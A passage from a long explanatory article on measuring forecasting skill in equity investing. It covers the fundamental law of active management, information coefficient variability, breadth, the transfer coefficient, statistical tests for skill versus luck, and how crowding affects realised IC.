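For the manager with 500 stocks, the standard deviation of the monthly IC is $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, so the monthly IR is 0.03/0.045, or 0.67. Multiplying by √12 gives the annual IR of 2.3, which is also 0.03 × √6,000, where 6,000 is the number of forecasts a year. If the monthly IC instead has a standard deviation of 0.10, the monthly IR is 0.30 and the annual IR is 1.04.

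The expected active return is the same in both cases, and only the risk differs. If $s_R$ is 1, the true tracking error is $std(IC)\,\sqrt N$ times the predicted one, which here is 0.10 × 22.4, or 2.24 times. A manager who aims for a tracking error of 4% a year can expect an active return of 9.3%, but with a tracking error of about 8.9%.

An IR of 1.0 is exceptional by Grinold and Kahn's rule of thumb, so an IR of 2.3 from a fairly ordinary IC of 0.03 is itself a reason for suspicion.

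### A test on sixty strategies

To test how much the IC varies in practice, Qian and Hua studied 60 strategies for US stocks over 67 quarters from 1987 to 2003. The strategies used signals common among professional managers, such as price momentum, valuation, earnings surprises and financial leverage. Each quarter, Qian and Hua built a long-short portfolio for each signal from the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US companies. They removed exposure to the market, 13 other systematic factors and 55 industry factors, and set the predicted tracking error at 5% a year.

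The realised tracking error averaged 7.7% and ranged from 5.0% to 13.1%. Almost every strategy was riskier than predicted, even though the portfolios had no exposure to any risk factor in the model.

Qian and Hua compare the ICIR with the realised IR for two valuation signals. The first is a company's gross profit divided by its enterprise value, which is the market value of its shares plus its net debt. The second is the forward earnings yield, which is analysts' expected earnings divided by the share price. The last column shows the IR that Grinold's law gives for the same data, with the number of stocks as the breadth.

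| Signal | Realised tracking error | Realised IR | ICIR | IC × √N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit to enterprise value | 6.9% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.26 |
| Forward earnings yield | 8.7% | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

The law overstates the first IR by 40% and the second by 84%, while the ICIR is almost exactly right for both. Treating $s_R$ as constant therefore caused little error in this test. But some of that accuracy arises because Qian and Hua constructed the portfolios by the rule that the formula assumes, with no limits on short selling and no trading costs, so the ICIR may not be as accurate for an ordinary fund.

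A second test is more demanding because it uses only information a manager would have had at the time. Qian and Hua estimated $std(IC)\,\sqrt N$ for each strategy in the first half of the period and divided its risk target by that number in the second half. Realised tracking error in the second half then averaged 4.7%, close to the 5% they wanted, compared with 7.6% without the correction. It also varied less across strategies, with a standard deviation of 0.76% instead of 1.45%.

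The correction works because strategies with an unsteady IC tend to stay unsteady, but less so. Differences in IC variability between strategies in the first half explained 52% of the differences in the second half. The slope was about 0.49, so a strategy whose IC was unusually variable in the first half kept only about half of that excess in the second. A manager should therefore probably move each estimate part of the way towards the average for all strategies.

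### Why the IC varies, and what reduces the risk

Qian and Hua argue that any signal that predicts returns must be related to something that moves many stocks together. Even if cheap stocks tend to beat expensive ones, they will do worse as a group in some quarters, for example when investors become enthusiastic about fast-growing companies. A portfolio that buys cheap stocks and shorts expensive ones then loses on hundreds of positions at once. A risk model with a limited number of factors will miss some of this common movement, and the missing part appears as variation in the IC.

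A manager can diversify this risk by adding a different signal, but not by adding more stocks ranked by the same signal. Suppose a manager has two signals, each with an average monthly IC of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If their ICs are uncorrelated over time, an equal mix has an annual IR of 1.47, compared with 1.04 for either signal alone. If the correlation between their ICs is 0.8, the mix has an IR of only 1.10.

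Many researchers instead check whether two signals rank the stocks differently on each date, but signals that do can still fail in the same months. Nunes proves that, without further assumptions, the correlation between two signals doesn't limit the correlation between their profits, or vice versa. Qian, Hua and two co-authors had reached a similar conclusion from simulations in 2004, finding that the correlation between ICs over time mattered more for diversification than the correlation between the signals.

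### Why breadth is hard to count

Breadth is easy to count only when the bets are independent. Suppose a manager expects interest rates to rise and buys 40 bank stocks. If that view is wrong, most of the positions will probably lose money together, so the manager has made closer to one bet than 40. Menchero (2017) writes in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management* that many practitioners use the number of stocks as the breadth, which typically makes the expected IR too high.

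Correlation can also increase breadth. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2006), in *The Fundamental Law of Active Portfolio Management*, define the implied breadth as the squared ratio of the portfolio's expected IR to its IC, and apply the definition to two equally risky stocks. Say that both have a specific risk of 10% and the IC is 0.05. Grinold's rule for scaling forecasts gives +0.5% for the stock that the manager prefers and −0.5% for the other. Buying the first and shorting the second has an expected gain of 1% whatever the correlation, but the risk varies a great deal:

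| Correlation between the stocks | Risk of the pair | Expected IR | Implied breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3% | 0.158 | 10 |
| 0 | 14.1% | 0.071 | 2 |
| −0.8 | 19.0% | 0.053 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of $\rho$, the implied breadth is $2/(1-\rho)$. Clarke and colleagues print $2(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which would give 18.0 and 0.22 for the first and last rows of the table, but this appears to be an algebra error. Their own definition and Menchero's formula for two assets both give the figures in the table.

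A breadth of ten makes little sense as a count of bets when there are only two stocks. The figure is that high because the short position hedges most of the long position's risk. The calculation also assumes that the IC is still 0.05 when the stocks are nearly identical. That is a strong assumption, because the manager has to predict the difference between their returns, which is usually small.

Clarke and colleagues found the same difficulty in an example with the stock markets of 21 developed countries outside North America, assuming an IC of 0.10 throughout. They first gave each country a random score. The implied breadth was 63.4 when they converted the scores into forecasts by Grinold's rule, and 20.3 when they used a conversion that allowed for the correlations between countries. They then replaced the random scores with a single forecast that Europe would beat the Pacific region. The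 breadth under Grinold's rule was 14.0, but it rose to 58.6 when they assigned the same high and low scores to countries arbitrarily. They conclude that breadth and the IC depend on each other when returns are correlated, so a manager can't estimate one and then choose the other freely.

Trading more often doesn't necessarily add breadth either. Suppose the manager with 500 stocks rebalances every week but still forecasts only once a month. A week has about a quarter of the month's expected return and half of its volatility, so the weekly IC is about 0.015. The manager now uses each forecast four times, but at half the IC, so the IR doesn't change. It would rise only if the manager had new information each week.

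Managers often cite the fundamental law of active management as a reason to add stocks, add factors to a forecasting model, trade more often or relax constraints. In *Estimation Error and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, Michaud, Esch and Michaud use simulations to argue that these changes are often unreliable ways to improve an optimised portfolio, because the law ignores estimation error.

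### How far more stocks can help

Ding and Martin revised the law by letting the true IC vary at random around a constant average. Their formula, as Menchero gives it, is

$$IR = \frac{\overline{IC}\,\sqrt N}{\sqrt{1-\overline{IC}^2+N\sigma_{IC}^2}},$$

where $\sigma_{IC}$ is the standard deviation of the true IC, before sampling error. If it is zero, the formula is almost the same as Grinold's law. Otherwise the term $N\sigma_{IC}^2$ grows with the number of stocks, and the IR can never exceed $\overline{IC}/\sigma_{IC}$.

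For the 500-stock manager, the measured IC has a variance of 0.10², or 0.01. Sampling error accounts for 1/500, or 0.002, which leaves 0.008 for the true IC, a standard deviation of 0.089. Here are the annual IRs for the same skill applied to different numbers of stocks:

| Number of stocks | Grinold's law | Ding and Martin's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 2.32 | 1.04 |
| 2,000 | 4.65 | 1.13 |
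| Unlimited | No limit | 1.16 |

Going from 500 stocks to 2,000 doubles the IR under Grinold's law but raises it by less than a tenth under Ding and Martin's. Most of the extra stocks would be small companies that cost more to trade, so the manager could easily end up worse off. *Turnover-Adjusted Information Ratio* (2021) extends the relationship between IC and IR to include IC volatility and turnover costs.

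It matters which standard deviation a formula requires. If 0.10 were the standard deviation of the true IC rather than the measured IC, Ding and Martin's formula would give the 500-stock manager an IR of 0.95.

Menchero objects that their model has only one common factor, and proposes a version that works with any set of correlations between stocks. It replaces the IC with "signal quality", the root-mean-square of the stocks' individual expected IRs. It replaces the square root of breadth with a "diversification coefficient", which multiplies signal quality to give the best possible portfolio's expected IR. For uncorrelated stocks, this coefficient is √N.

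Even weak common movements among stocks reduce the coefficient sharply. In one of Menchero's examples, a portfolio of 2,500 stocks has a coefficient of 50 if the stocks are uncorrelated. If the signal is exposed to a single risk factor whose volatility is 5% of each stock's specific risk, the coefficient falls below 20.

Menchero also calculated the coefficient for common signals in three US indexes, using a commercial risk model as of April 2015:

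| Signal | S&P 500 | Russell 1000 | Russell 3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 26.7 | 32.4 | 41.6 |
| Value | 18.5 | 22.0 | 27.3 |
| Momentum | 14.0 | 16.3 | 18.8 |
| Company size | 16.0 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| √N | 22.4 | 31.6 | 54.8 |

For momentum in the Russell 3000, the coefficient corresponds to a breadth of about 350, not 3,000. For company size, oddly, the coefficient falls as the number of stocks rises. The Russell 3000 includes many very small companies with extreme size scores, so signal quality is more than double that in the S&P 500. Expected IR rises only from 0.24 to 0.30, so the coefficient has to fall. The split of an IR between skill and breadth therefore depends partly on how the two are defined.

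Menchero's method takes the risk model as given. The signals in the table are factors in that model, so the model includes their risk. For a new signal that the model doesn't cover, as in Qian and Hua's 60 strategies, the diversification coefficient would probably be too high.

### Constraints and the transfer coefficient

Few managers can hold exactly the positions their forecasts imply. In Clarke and colleagues' example with 21 countries, the best portfolio would have held 32.8 percentage points less in French stocks than the benchmark. But French stocks made up only 9.2% of the benchmark, so a fund that couldn't sell short could hold at most 9.2 points less.

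Clarke, de Silva and Thorley introduced the transfer coefficient (TC) in 2002 to measure this loss. It is the correlation between the positions that a manager holds and the positions that the forecasts alone would call for, after adjusting both for risk. Menchero shows that it also equals the predicted correlation between the returns of the two portfolios. The law becomes

$$IR = TC\times IC\times\sqrt{BR}.$$

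In the country example, the fund couldn't sell short and had to keep each country within 20 percentage points of its benchmark weight. These constraints reduced the expected monthly IR from 0.450 to 0.302, so the transfer coefficient was 0.671.

Typical constraints can lower the transfer coefficient much more. Capon (2002) reports in *The cost of constraint* that a 50% limit on annual turnover gave a transfer coefficient of 0.73 in the original study. Adding a ban on short selling and a requirement to match the benchmark's mix of large and small companies reduced it to 0.3. Long-short strategies achieved 0.7 to 0.8.

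Constraints also make it harder to judge forecasts from a fund's results. Clarke and colleagues split the realised active return into two parts:

$$a = \left[TC\times IC + \sqrt{1-TC^2}\times c\right]\sqrt N\,\omega\,s_R.$$

Here $c$ is the correlation between returns and the part of the positions caused by the constraints. Its expected value is zero, but in any one month it can raise or lower the active return. In September 2004, the month of the country example, the IC was 0.068 and $c$ was 0.058. The portfolio's active return was 0.41%, of which 0.21% came from the forecasts and 0.20% from the chance effect of the constraints. With a transfer coefficient of 0.3, the multipliers are 0.3 for the IC and 0.95 for $c$. If the IC and $c$ have equal variance, the forecasts account for only 9% of the variance of the active return.

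A manager gains more from looser constraints when the IC is steadier. With constant skill, a transfer coefficient of 0.5 would cut the 500-stock manager's IR from 2.32 to 1.16. If the monthly IC has a standard deviation of 0.10, the same constraints lower the IR only from 1.04 to 0.82, because they also reduce the risk from swings in the IC. The 0.82 assumes that $c$ varies only by sampling error, which is probably optimistic, since a ban on short selling tends to push a fund towards small companies and so adds a common risk.

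Ye (2008), in *How Variation in Signal Quality Affects Performance*, also finds that being able to take more short positions helps managers with a stable IC but may hurt those with an unstable IC.

### Reading a published ICIR

Papers differ in whether they annualize the ICIR. Qian and Hua's figures of 0.91 and 0.41 are annual. *AlphaDiverse* (2026), which uses AI agents to search for trading signals, multiplies its portfolio IR by √252, for the number of trading days in a year, but doesn't annualize its ICIR. *EvoQuantLab* (2026) also annualizes only the IR. If daily ICs are independent, a daily ICIR of 0.10 corresponds to an annual figure of about 1.6, which is close to an annual IR of 1.5 even though the daily number looks much smaller.

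Annualizing an ICIR by √252 can be badly wrong if the forecasts cover more than one day. Suppose an analyst computes an IC every day for returns over the next 20 days. Consecutive ICs share 19 of those days, so they are far from independent. Multiplying an ICIR of 0.5 by √252 would give 7.9 a year. But a year has only about 12.6 separate 20-day periods, and multiplying by √12.6 gives a more reasonable 1.8.

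Papers can also use the name "information ratio" for different quantities. *Deep Learning for Short Term Equity Trend Forecasting* (2025) defines both "ICIR" and "Information Ratio (IR)" as the average IC divided by its standard deviation. This "IR" doesn't include portfolio returns, so readers can't compare it with a fund's IR. Even when a paper defines the two separately, they may describe different portfolios. The IR in *AlphaDiverse* is for a portfolio that buys the top 20% of stocks in equal amounts and shorts nothing, so it may differ from the annualized ICIR, which assumes a position in every stock in proportion to its forecast.

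## Telling skill from luck

An unskilled manager can have a good IC or IR for years by luck. To judge a record, analysts divide the IC or IR by its standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone moves it. The result is the t-statistic. An unskilled manager has about a 2% chance of a t-statistic above 2, so many analysts treat values above 2 as evidence of skill.

### One month's IC

For a single date with $N$ stocks, the standard error of the IC is roughly $1/\sqrt N$, as in the derivation of Grinold's law. If forecasts and returns are standardized, the IC is the average of their products, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i y_i$. When the forecasts are worthless and the stocks are independent, each product has mean zero and variance 1, so the average has variance $1/N$. With 500 stocks the standard error is 0.045, which is larger than the IC of 0.03 that a manager might hope to detect.

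Feng Zhang, Ruite Guo and Honggao Cao simulated this for *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models*, using the slightly more exact $1/\sqrt{N-3}$. Here are their results for a forecaster with a true IC of 0.05:

| Number of stocks | Standard error | Middle 95% of measured ICs | Top fifth of stocks trailed bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.146 | −0.22 to 0.33 | 38% of trials |
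| 500 | 0.045 | −0.04 to 0.13 | 16% |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.1% |

If a forecaster with an IC of 0.05, which many managers regard as good, ranked 50 stocks, the stocks at the top would do worse than those at the bottom in more than a third of months. Coggin and Hunter warned in 1983 that an IC based on 30 stocks varies by plus or minus 0.35 by chance. They concluded that sampling error explained all the differences between the analysts they studied and all the changes over time in the ICs of two commercial valuation models.

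### The average over many months

Averaging over $T$ independent dates reduces the standard error to $std(IC)/\sqrt T$, so

$$t = \frac{\overline{IC}}{std(IC)/\sqrt T} = ICIR\times\sqrt T,$$

where the ICIR is the per-period figure, before annualizing. Take the manager with an average IC of 0.03 on 500 stocks, and 60 months of data. If sampling error is the only reason the IC varies, t is 5.2, which luck would almost never produce. If the monthly IC has a standard deviation of 0.10, t is 2.3, and about one unskilled manager in a hundred would do as well.

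Guo and colleagues liken the ICIR to a t-statistic, but the t-statistic is the ICIR multiplied by $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of periods. With monthly ICs, an ICIR of 0.3 gives a t-statistic of 1.0 after one year and 2.3 after five.

Nunes credits Zhuanxin Ding and Yixiao Sun (2023) with the distribution theory for measured ICs, including the case where the true IC changes over time. As in Ding and Martin's formula, adding stocks reduces the sampling error but not the variation in the true IC. If the 500-stock manager could forecast 3,000 stocks equally well, t would rise only from 2.3 to 2.5, while five more years of data would raise it to 3.3.

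Zhang and colleagues separated these two sources of variation for 22 sets of ICs from earlier studies. The standard deviation of the time-varying part was between 91% and 99% of the total. Standard deviations don't add up, so those percentages exaggerate a little, but even as a share of variance the range is 82% to 98%. They also calculated how many months of data each signal would need before its average IC was significantly above zero, at the 5% level in a one-sided test:

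| Signal | Stocks | Average IC | Standard deviation of IC | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings to price | 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.132 | 582 |
| Book value to price | 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.125 | 349 |
| 12-month momentum | 3,000 | 0.037 | 0.144 | 41 |
| Cash flow to price | 3,000 | 0.031 | 0.089 | 22 |
| Several factors combined | 7,500 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 10 |

The data for the first four signals run from December 1978 to August 2009, or 369 months. So more than 30 years of data were not enough to tell skill from luck for earnings to price among 1,000 stocks.

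These results seem to contradict Coggin and Hunter, who attributed all the variation to sampling error. The number of stocks may explain the difference. If the true IC has a standard deviation of 0.09, its variation accounts for only about a fifth of the variance of an IC measured on 30 stocks, and an analyst could easily miss it.

### How long an information ratio takes to prove itself

A fund's active returns allow the same kind of test. Over $Y$ years, the average active return has a standard error equal to the annual tracking error divided by $\sqrt Y$, so

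$$t = IR\times\sqrt Y, \qquad Y = \left(\frac{2}{IR}\right)^2 \text{ for } t = 2.$$

An IR of 0.5, which is good by Grinold and Kahn's rule of thumb, takes 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. An IR of 0.3 takes 44 years, and an exceptional IR of 1.0 takes four. Measuring returns daily instead of monthly doesn't reduce the number of years needed, because the IR per period falls as the periods get shorter.

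Even after sixteen years, a manager whose true IR is 0.5 has only an even chance of a t-statistic above 2. An 80% chance takes about 32 years. Few investors would wait that long to judge a manager, and few managers stay in one job long enough.

The IC can separate skill from luck somewhat sooner than the IR can when constraints keep the portfolio from fully following the forecasts. The 500-stock manager's annual IR was 0.82 when the monthly IC had a standard deviation of 0.10 and the transfer coefficient was 0.5. Five years of returns then give a t-statistic of 1.8, compared with 2.3 from the ICs.

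### Overlapping horizons, autocorrelation and shared shocks

So far every period has counted as a separate piece of evidence. That is badly wrong when horizons overlap, as with the earlier daily ICs for 20-day returns. If the horizon is $h$ days and the signal changes slowly, two ICs that are $k$ days apart have a correlation of roughly $1-k/h$. Compared with independent ICs, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

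$$1+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{h}\right) = h.$$

With 20-day returns, the true standard error is about 4.5 (√20) times the naive one, so a reported t-statistic of 6 should be about 1.3.

The usual remedy is the Newey–West standard error, which adds the estimated autocovariances $\hat\gamma_k$ of the ICs to their variance $\hat\gamma_0$, with smaller weights at longer lags:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{NW} = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{k}{L+1}\right)\hat\gamma_k, \qquad t_{NW} = \frac{\overline{IC}}{\hat\sigma_{NW}/\sqrt T}.$$

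Two 2026 papers use this t-statistic with five lags. *Fast Numbers, Slow Language* studies signals from company earnings, and *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* tests whether models' readings of news rank the price moves around it. Five lags may be plenty for one-day returns, but for 20-day returns they would multiply the naive standard error by only 2.3, when the correct factor is 4.5. Even 19 lags would give only 3.7, because the weights shrink the long-lag terms. An analyst with heavily overlapping horizons should therefore use many more lags than the overlap seems to require, or keep only every 20th date.

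Nunes also recommends a block bootstrap. The analyst cuts the history into blocks of consecutive dates, draws blocks at random to build thousands of artificial histories, and measures how much the average IC varies across them. Blocks that are long compared with the horizon preserve most of the dependence between neighbouring dates.

Even without overlap, ICs can be autocorrelated, since a style of investing may stay in favour for months. If each month's IC has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous month's, and the correlation decays geometrically, the standard error rises by 22% and the manager's t falls from 2.3 to 1.9. Zhang and colleagues assume independence, citing evidence that the autocorrelation is small. They argue that if it were large, managers could profit by switching to whichever signals had worked recently, and their trading would remove it.

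Shared shocks are a problem when an analyst pools the data. If the analyst treats the manager's 30,000 rows (500 stocks over 60 months) as independent, a correlation of 0.03 has a t of 0.03 × √30,000, or 5.2, the same figure as before. It is wrong because stocks that react to the same news aren't separate pieces of evidence. Computing one IC per date avoids the error because each date then counts once, however many stocks it contains. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* clusters the standard errors in its pooled regressions by date and by firm, which allows for any correlation among stocks on the same date and among observations of the same company. It also checks the results with Driscoll–Kraay standard errors, which allow a shock to carry over from one date to later ones.

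### Noticing that a model has stopped working

A manager with an established model has a different problem, which is to notice when its IC has fallen. Zhang and colleagues propose two procedures. In the first, the manager averages the ICs of the past 12 months and raises an alarm if the average is below

$$IC_0 - 1.645\,\frac{std(IC)}{\sqrt{12}},$$

where $IC_0$ is the IC the model should have. For an $IC_0$ of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.012. The second procedure tests each month's IC separately and counts the failures. If a working model fails 5% of the monthly tests, it has about a 2% chance of failing three or more in a year.

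Here are the chances of detecting a decline within 12 months, when the standard deviation is 0.08 and both procedures have a 5% rate of false alarms:

| Fall in the true IC | Average of 12 months | Count of monthly failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 9% |
| 0.03 | 37% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 45% |

The average works better because the count ignores how bad each failure was. Still, if a model loses all its skill, falling from 0.05 to zero, there is a 30% chance that it will trigger no alarm during the year. A 36-month average would detect a fall of 0.03 about 73% of the time, but by then the fund might have followed a poor model for three years.

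Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely. A manager who runs it once a year for ten years has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the model never deteriorates.

### Testing a difference in squared error

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for error measures in 1995. It has the same form as the t-statistic for an IC. For each date, the analyst subtracts the model's loss, such as its squared error, from the benchmark's. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, usually with a Newey–West correction. With many stocks, averaging the differences across stocks on each date first keeps shared shocks from inflating the result.

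The test has a problem when the benchmark is a special case of the model. A forecast of zero, for example, is a special case of any regression, with all the coefficients set to zero. *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2006) points out that if the benchmark is right, the larger model has to estimate coefficients whose true value is zero. Errors in these estimates add noise to its forecasts and raise its expected MSE above the benchmark's. Equal MSEs would therefore be a sign that the larger model contains useful information.

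Clark and West correct for this by subtracting the noise from the larger model's squared error. For a return $r_t$, a benchmark forecast $b_t$ and a model forecast $\hat r_t$, the adjusted difference is

$$c_t = (r_t-b_t)^2 - \left[(r_t-\hat r_t)^2 - (b_t-\hat r_t)^2\right].$$

With a benchmark of zero, this becomes

$$c_t = r_t^2 - (r_t-\hat r_t)^2 + \hat r_t^2 = 2\,r_t\hat r_t.$$

The Clark–West test against a zero forecast is therefore a test of whether the average of forecast times return is positive. An investor who takes a position proportional to the forecast earns exactly that product. Here are four invented months:

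| Forecast | Return | Squared error of zero | Squared error of model | Forecast × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4% | +3% | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| −4% | −1% | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| +4% | −2% | 4 | 36 | −8 |
| −4% | −2% | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | | 4.5 | 12.5 | 4 |

The model's MSE is 12.5, almost three times the 4.5 of a forecast of zero, but the investor made money. The average squared forecast is 16, so the adjusted difference is 4.5 − 12.5 + 16 = 8, twice the average profit. The t-statistic is only 0.9, and four months are too few to establish skill.

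Dividing the average product by its standard error gives the Sharpe ratio of this strategy times $\sqrt T$. The Clark–West test is therefore the same calculation as a test of the strategy's profits. Like a correlation, the result doesn't change if every forecast doubles. The earlier forecasts with an IC of 0.05 and four times too much variation would pass the test with enough data, even though their R² was −2%.

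The Diebold–Mariano difference against a forecast of zero is $2r_t\hat r_t - \hat r_t^2$. Half of this is an investor's profit from holding a position of $\hat r_t$, minus half the squared position. The squared term penalizes positions that are too large. The Diebold–Mariano test therefore suits investors who use forecasts without rescaling them, and the Clark–West test suits those who will rescale them.

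In a cross-section, the Clark–West test, like the MSE, gives turbulent dates more weight than the average IC does. In the earlier example with a calm month and a turbulent one, the average IC is +0.03, but the average product of forecast and return, with each date's averages subtracted first, is −0.075.

### Error reductions as a return series

*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) treats the loss differences as returns earned by switching from the benchmark to the model, and divides their average by their standard deviation to get a "Forecast Sharpe ratio". If the differences are not autocorrelated, this ratio is the Diebold–Mariano statistic divided by $\sqrt T$.

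He also borrows measures that focus on bad periods. The Sortino ratio divides the average gain by the root-mean-square of the losses, counting periods without a loss as zero. The Omega ratio is total gains divided by total losses, and the maximum drawdown is the largest cumulative loss from a previous peak. Two invented models with the same average improvement of 1 show what these measures add:

| Gains over the benchmark | Sharpe | Sortino | Omega | Maximum drawdown |
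|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, 3, −1 | 0.43 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 4, 4, −8, 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 8 |

A table of MSEs would show the two as equals, although the second model failed badly in one period.

Goulet Coulombe applied the measures to US economic forecasts from 2007 onwards. For GDP one quarter ahead, neural networks and some other models had a lower MSE than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists. But the survey had much better Sortino and Omega ratios than most of them because it rarely failed badly. The choice of measure mattered less in the M4 competition, which included 48,000 monthly series from many fields. The models with the lowest average errors there also tended to have the best risk-adjusted results.

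He adds an "Edge Ratio", which compares a model with its best rival in each period rather than with a fixed benchmark. A model scores well if it is sometimes clearly the best and never far behind when it isn't. The ratio could help an investor decide whether to add a new model to a collection, though a forecaster can identify the best rival only after the period ends.

Switching between these ratios does not add evidence of skill. A Forecast Sharpe ratio of 0.3 over 12 periods has a t-statistic of 1.0, the same as an ICIR of 0.3, and a Sortino ratio based on a few bad periods is probably even less certain.

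### The best of a hundred worthless signals

A t-statistic of 2 is much weaker evidence of skill if the analyst tried many signals and reported the best. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.5 on average. With 60 months of data and a monthly standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of an average IC is 0.0129, so the best of 100 worthless signals has an expected IC of 0.032, which is higher than the skilled manager's 0.03.

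| Worthless signals tried | Expected t-statistic of the best | Expected IC of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.042 |

If the analyst can also reverse signals with a negative IC, the expected t of the best of 100 rises to about 2.75 by luck alone. The inflation is smaller when the signals are similar, because they amount to fewer independent trials.

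Combining signals with hindsight has a similar effect. Nunes shows that if $K$ worthless signals cover $N$ stocks, the combination that best fits one date's returns has an expected R² of $K/(N-1)$. For 12 signals and 500 stocks this is 2.4%, equivalent to an IC of about 0.15. Comparing signals in pairs also multiplies the number of tests. A library of 50 signals has 1,225 pairs, and about 61 of them would look significantly related at the 5% level even if no signals were related.

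The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 signals and a one-sided 5% level, the best signal needs a t-statistic of 3.3 instead of 1.6. The skilled manager, whose monthly ICIR is 0.3, would need about ten years of data to reach 3.3.

Researchers with a long list of signals often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the signals they accept. They sort the signals by p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as good, from smallest to largest. The limit for each p-value is 5% times its position in the list, divided by the number of tests. They accept every signal up to the last one whose p-value is no larger than its limit. Say the five smallest of 100 p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0018 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The first five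 limits are 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015, 0.002 and 0.0025, so the procedure accepts four signals. Bonferroni's correction, which uses a limit of 0.0005 for every signal, accepts two.

Both methods treat each signal's p-value separately, so they can't use the correlations between signals. Halbert White's "reality check" uses them by resampling the dates for all the signals together and recording how well the best signal does by luck. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf extended this approach to identify which signals pass. The Model Confidence Set, which Goulet Coulombe cites for comparing error measures, starts with all the models and removes the worst until the differences among the rest are no longer statistically significant.

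All these corrections require a complete count of what the analyst tried, including unreported signals and different ways of building the test portfolio. In *Towards Financial World Modeling* (2026), the choice of backtest, the simulated trading used to score a model, changed the score much more than the choice of model did. Testing on returns that nobody has looked at is a better safeguard, because the best of 100 worthless signals has an expected IC of zero on new data. But an analyst who tries a second signal on those returns after the first one fails is selecting again.

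### When trading changes the measured skill

Investors' own trading also affects the IC, a problem that long records and careful corrections can't remove. Satchell and Williams distinguish an investor's underlying IC, the correlation between forecasts and future prices, from the realised IC, the correlation between the gains the investor expected and those still available at the price at which trades took place. In their model, investors buy or sell according to their forecasts, and the market price settles at a weighted average of all the forecasts, less a discount for risk.

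Suppose a share is worth $100 on average, and half the investors have no information and always forecast $100. The other half have some skill and currently forecast $110. The price settles at about $105. The unskilled investors expect it to fall by $5, while the skilled investors expect it to rise by $5 and are more likely to be right. When the skilled forecast is below $100, the unskilled investors buy just before a probable fall. Their realised IC is therefore negative, although their forecasts contain no information. With one skilled and one unskilled group, Satchell and Williams prove that the two realised ICs are equal and opposite, whatever the sizes of the groups.

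If the skilled group makes up a small share $f$ of investors, its realised IC is approximately

$$IC\times(1-f).$$

This is also a good approximation for large groups when ICs are as low as those in stock selection. An underlying IC of 0.05 becomes a realised IC of 0.045 when a tenth of investors share the forecast, and 0.025 when half do. That share includes everyone who trades on much the same view, so even a small fund's IC can fall if many others follow the same signals.

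More skill can eventually reduce the realised IC. With two groups of equal size, the realised IC peaks at 0.33 when the underlying IC is 0.82, then falls to zero as the forecasts become perfect. If every group has the same skill, size and attitude to risk, every realised IC is zero, however good the forecasts are. Satchell and Williams compare this to an arms race.

The model probably overstates the effect, because its investors never learn from the price. An uninformed investor who saw a price of $105 might reasonably suspect that someone knew something, and decide not to sell. The realised IC is still the right measure for a client to pay for, but it may mislead an employer who wants to know whether an analyst understands companies, especially if the analyst's market has become more crowded.

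Satchell and Williams give the example of a star picker of US stocks who moves to a small emerging market. Even if the forecasts are just as accurate there, the realised IC may be quite different, because it depends on how much the other investors in that market know.

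## Which measure tracks investment results

Firms pay for professional economic forecasts even when a naive model does about as well on RMSE and MAE. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, argued that this may be sensible, because a forecast's errors may have little to do with how much money it makes. They measured profits directly and found that these were only very weakly related to the usual error measures.

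For interest-rate forecasts, profits followed directional accuracy (the share of forecasts that correctly predict a rise or a fall) much more closely than they followed the size of the errors. For example, if rates change by +0.4, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.5 percentage points over four quarters, a forecaster who predicts +1.0, −0.9, +0.8 and −1.1 overshoots by 0.6 points every time. The RMSE is therefore 0.6, compared with 0.37 for a naive forecast of no change. But a trader who bets a fixed amount on the forecaster's predicted direction wins all four bets, while the naive forecast gives no direction to bet on.

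The trading rule partly explains this result. A trader who always bets the same amount uses only the direction of the forecast, so directional accuracy matters more than the size of the errors. A trader who bets more when the predicted change is larger also needs the predicted sizes to be informative. Leitch and Tanner concluded more broadly that, if their results are robust, least-squares regression may be unsuitable for many studies of economic behaviour.

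### Forecasts of the stock market

Cenesizoglu and Timmermann (2012), in *Do return prediction models add economic value?*, made a similar comparison for a large set of models of stock returns. Their baseline model used a constant equity premium, the average return on stocks above the risk-free rate. Very often, a model had a higher out-of-sample MSE than the baseline but still added economic value when its forecasts guided a portfolio. Models with lower errors generally added more value, but error explained only a small part of the differences in value between models.

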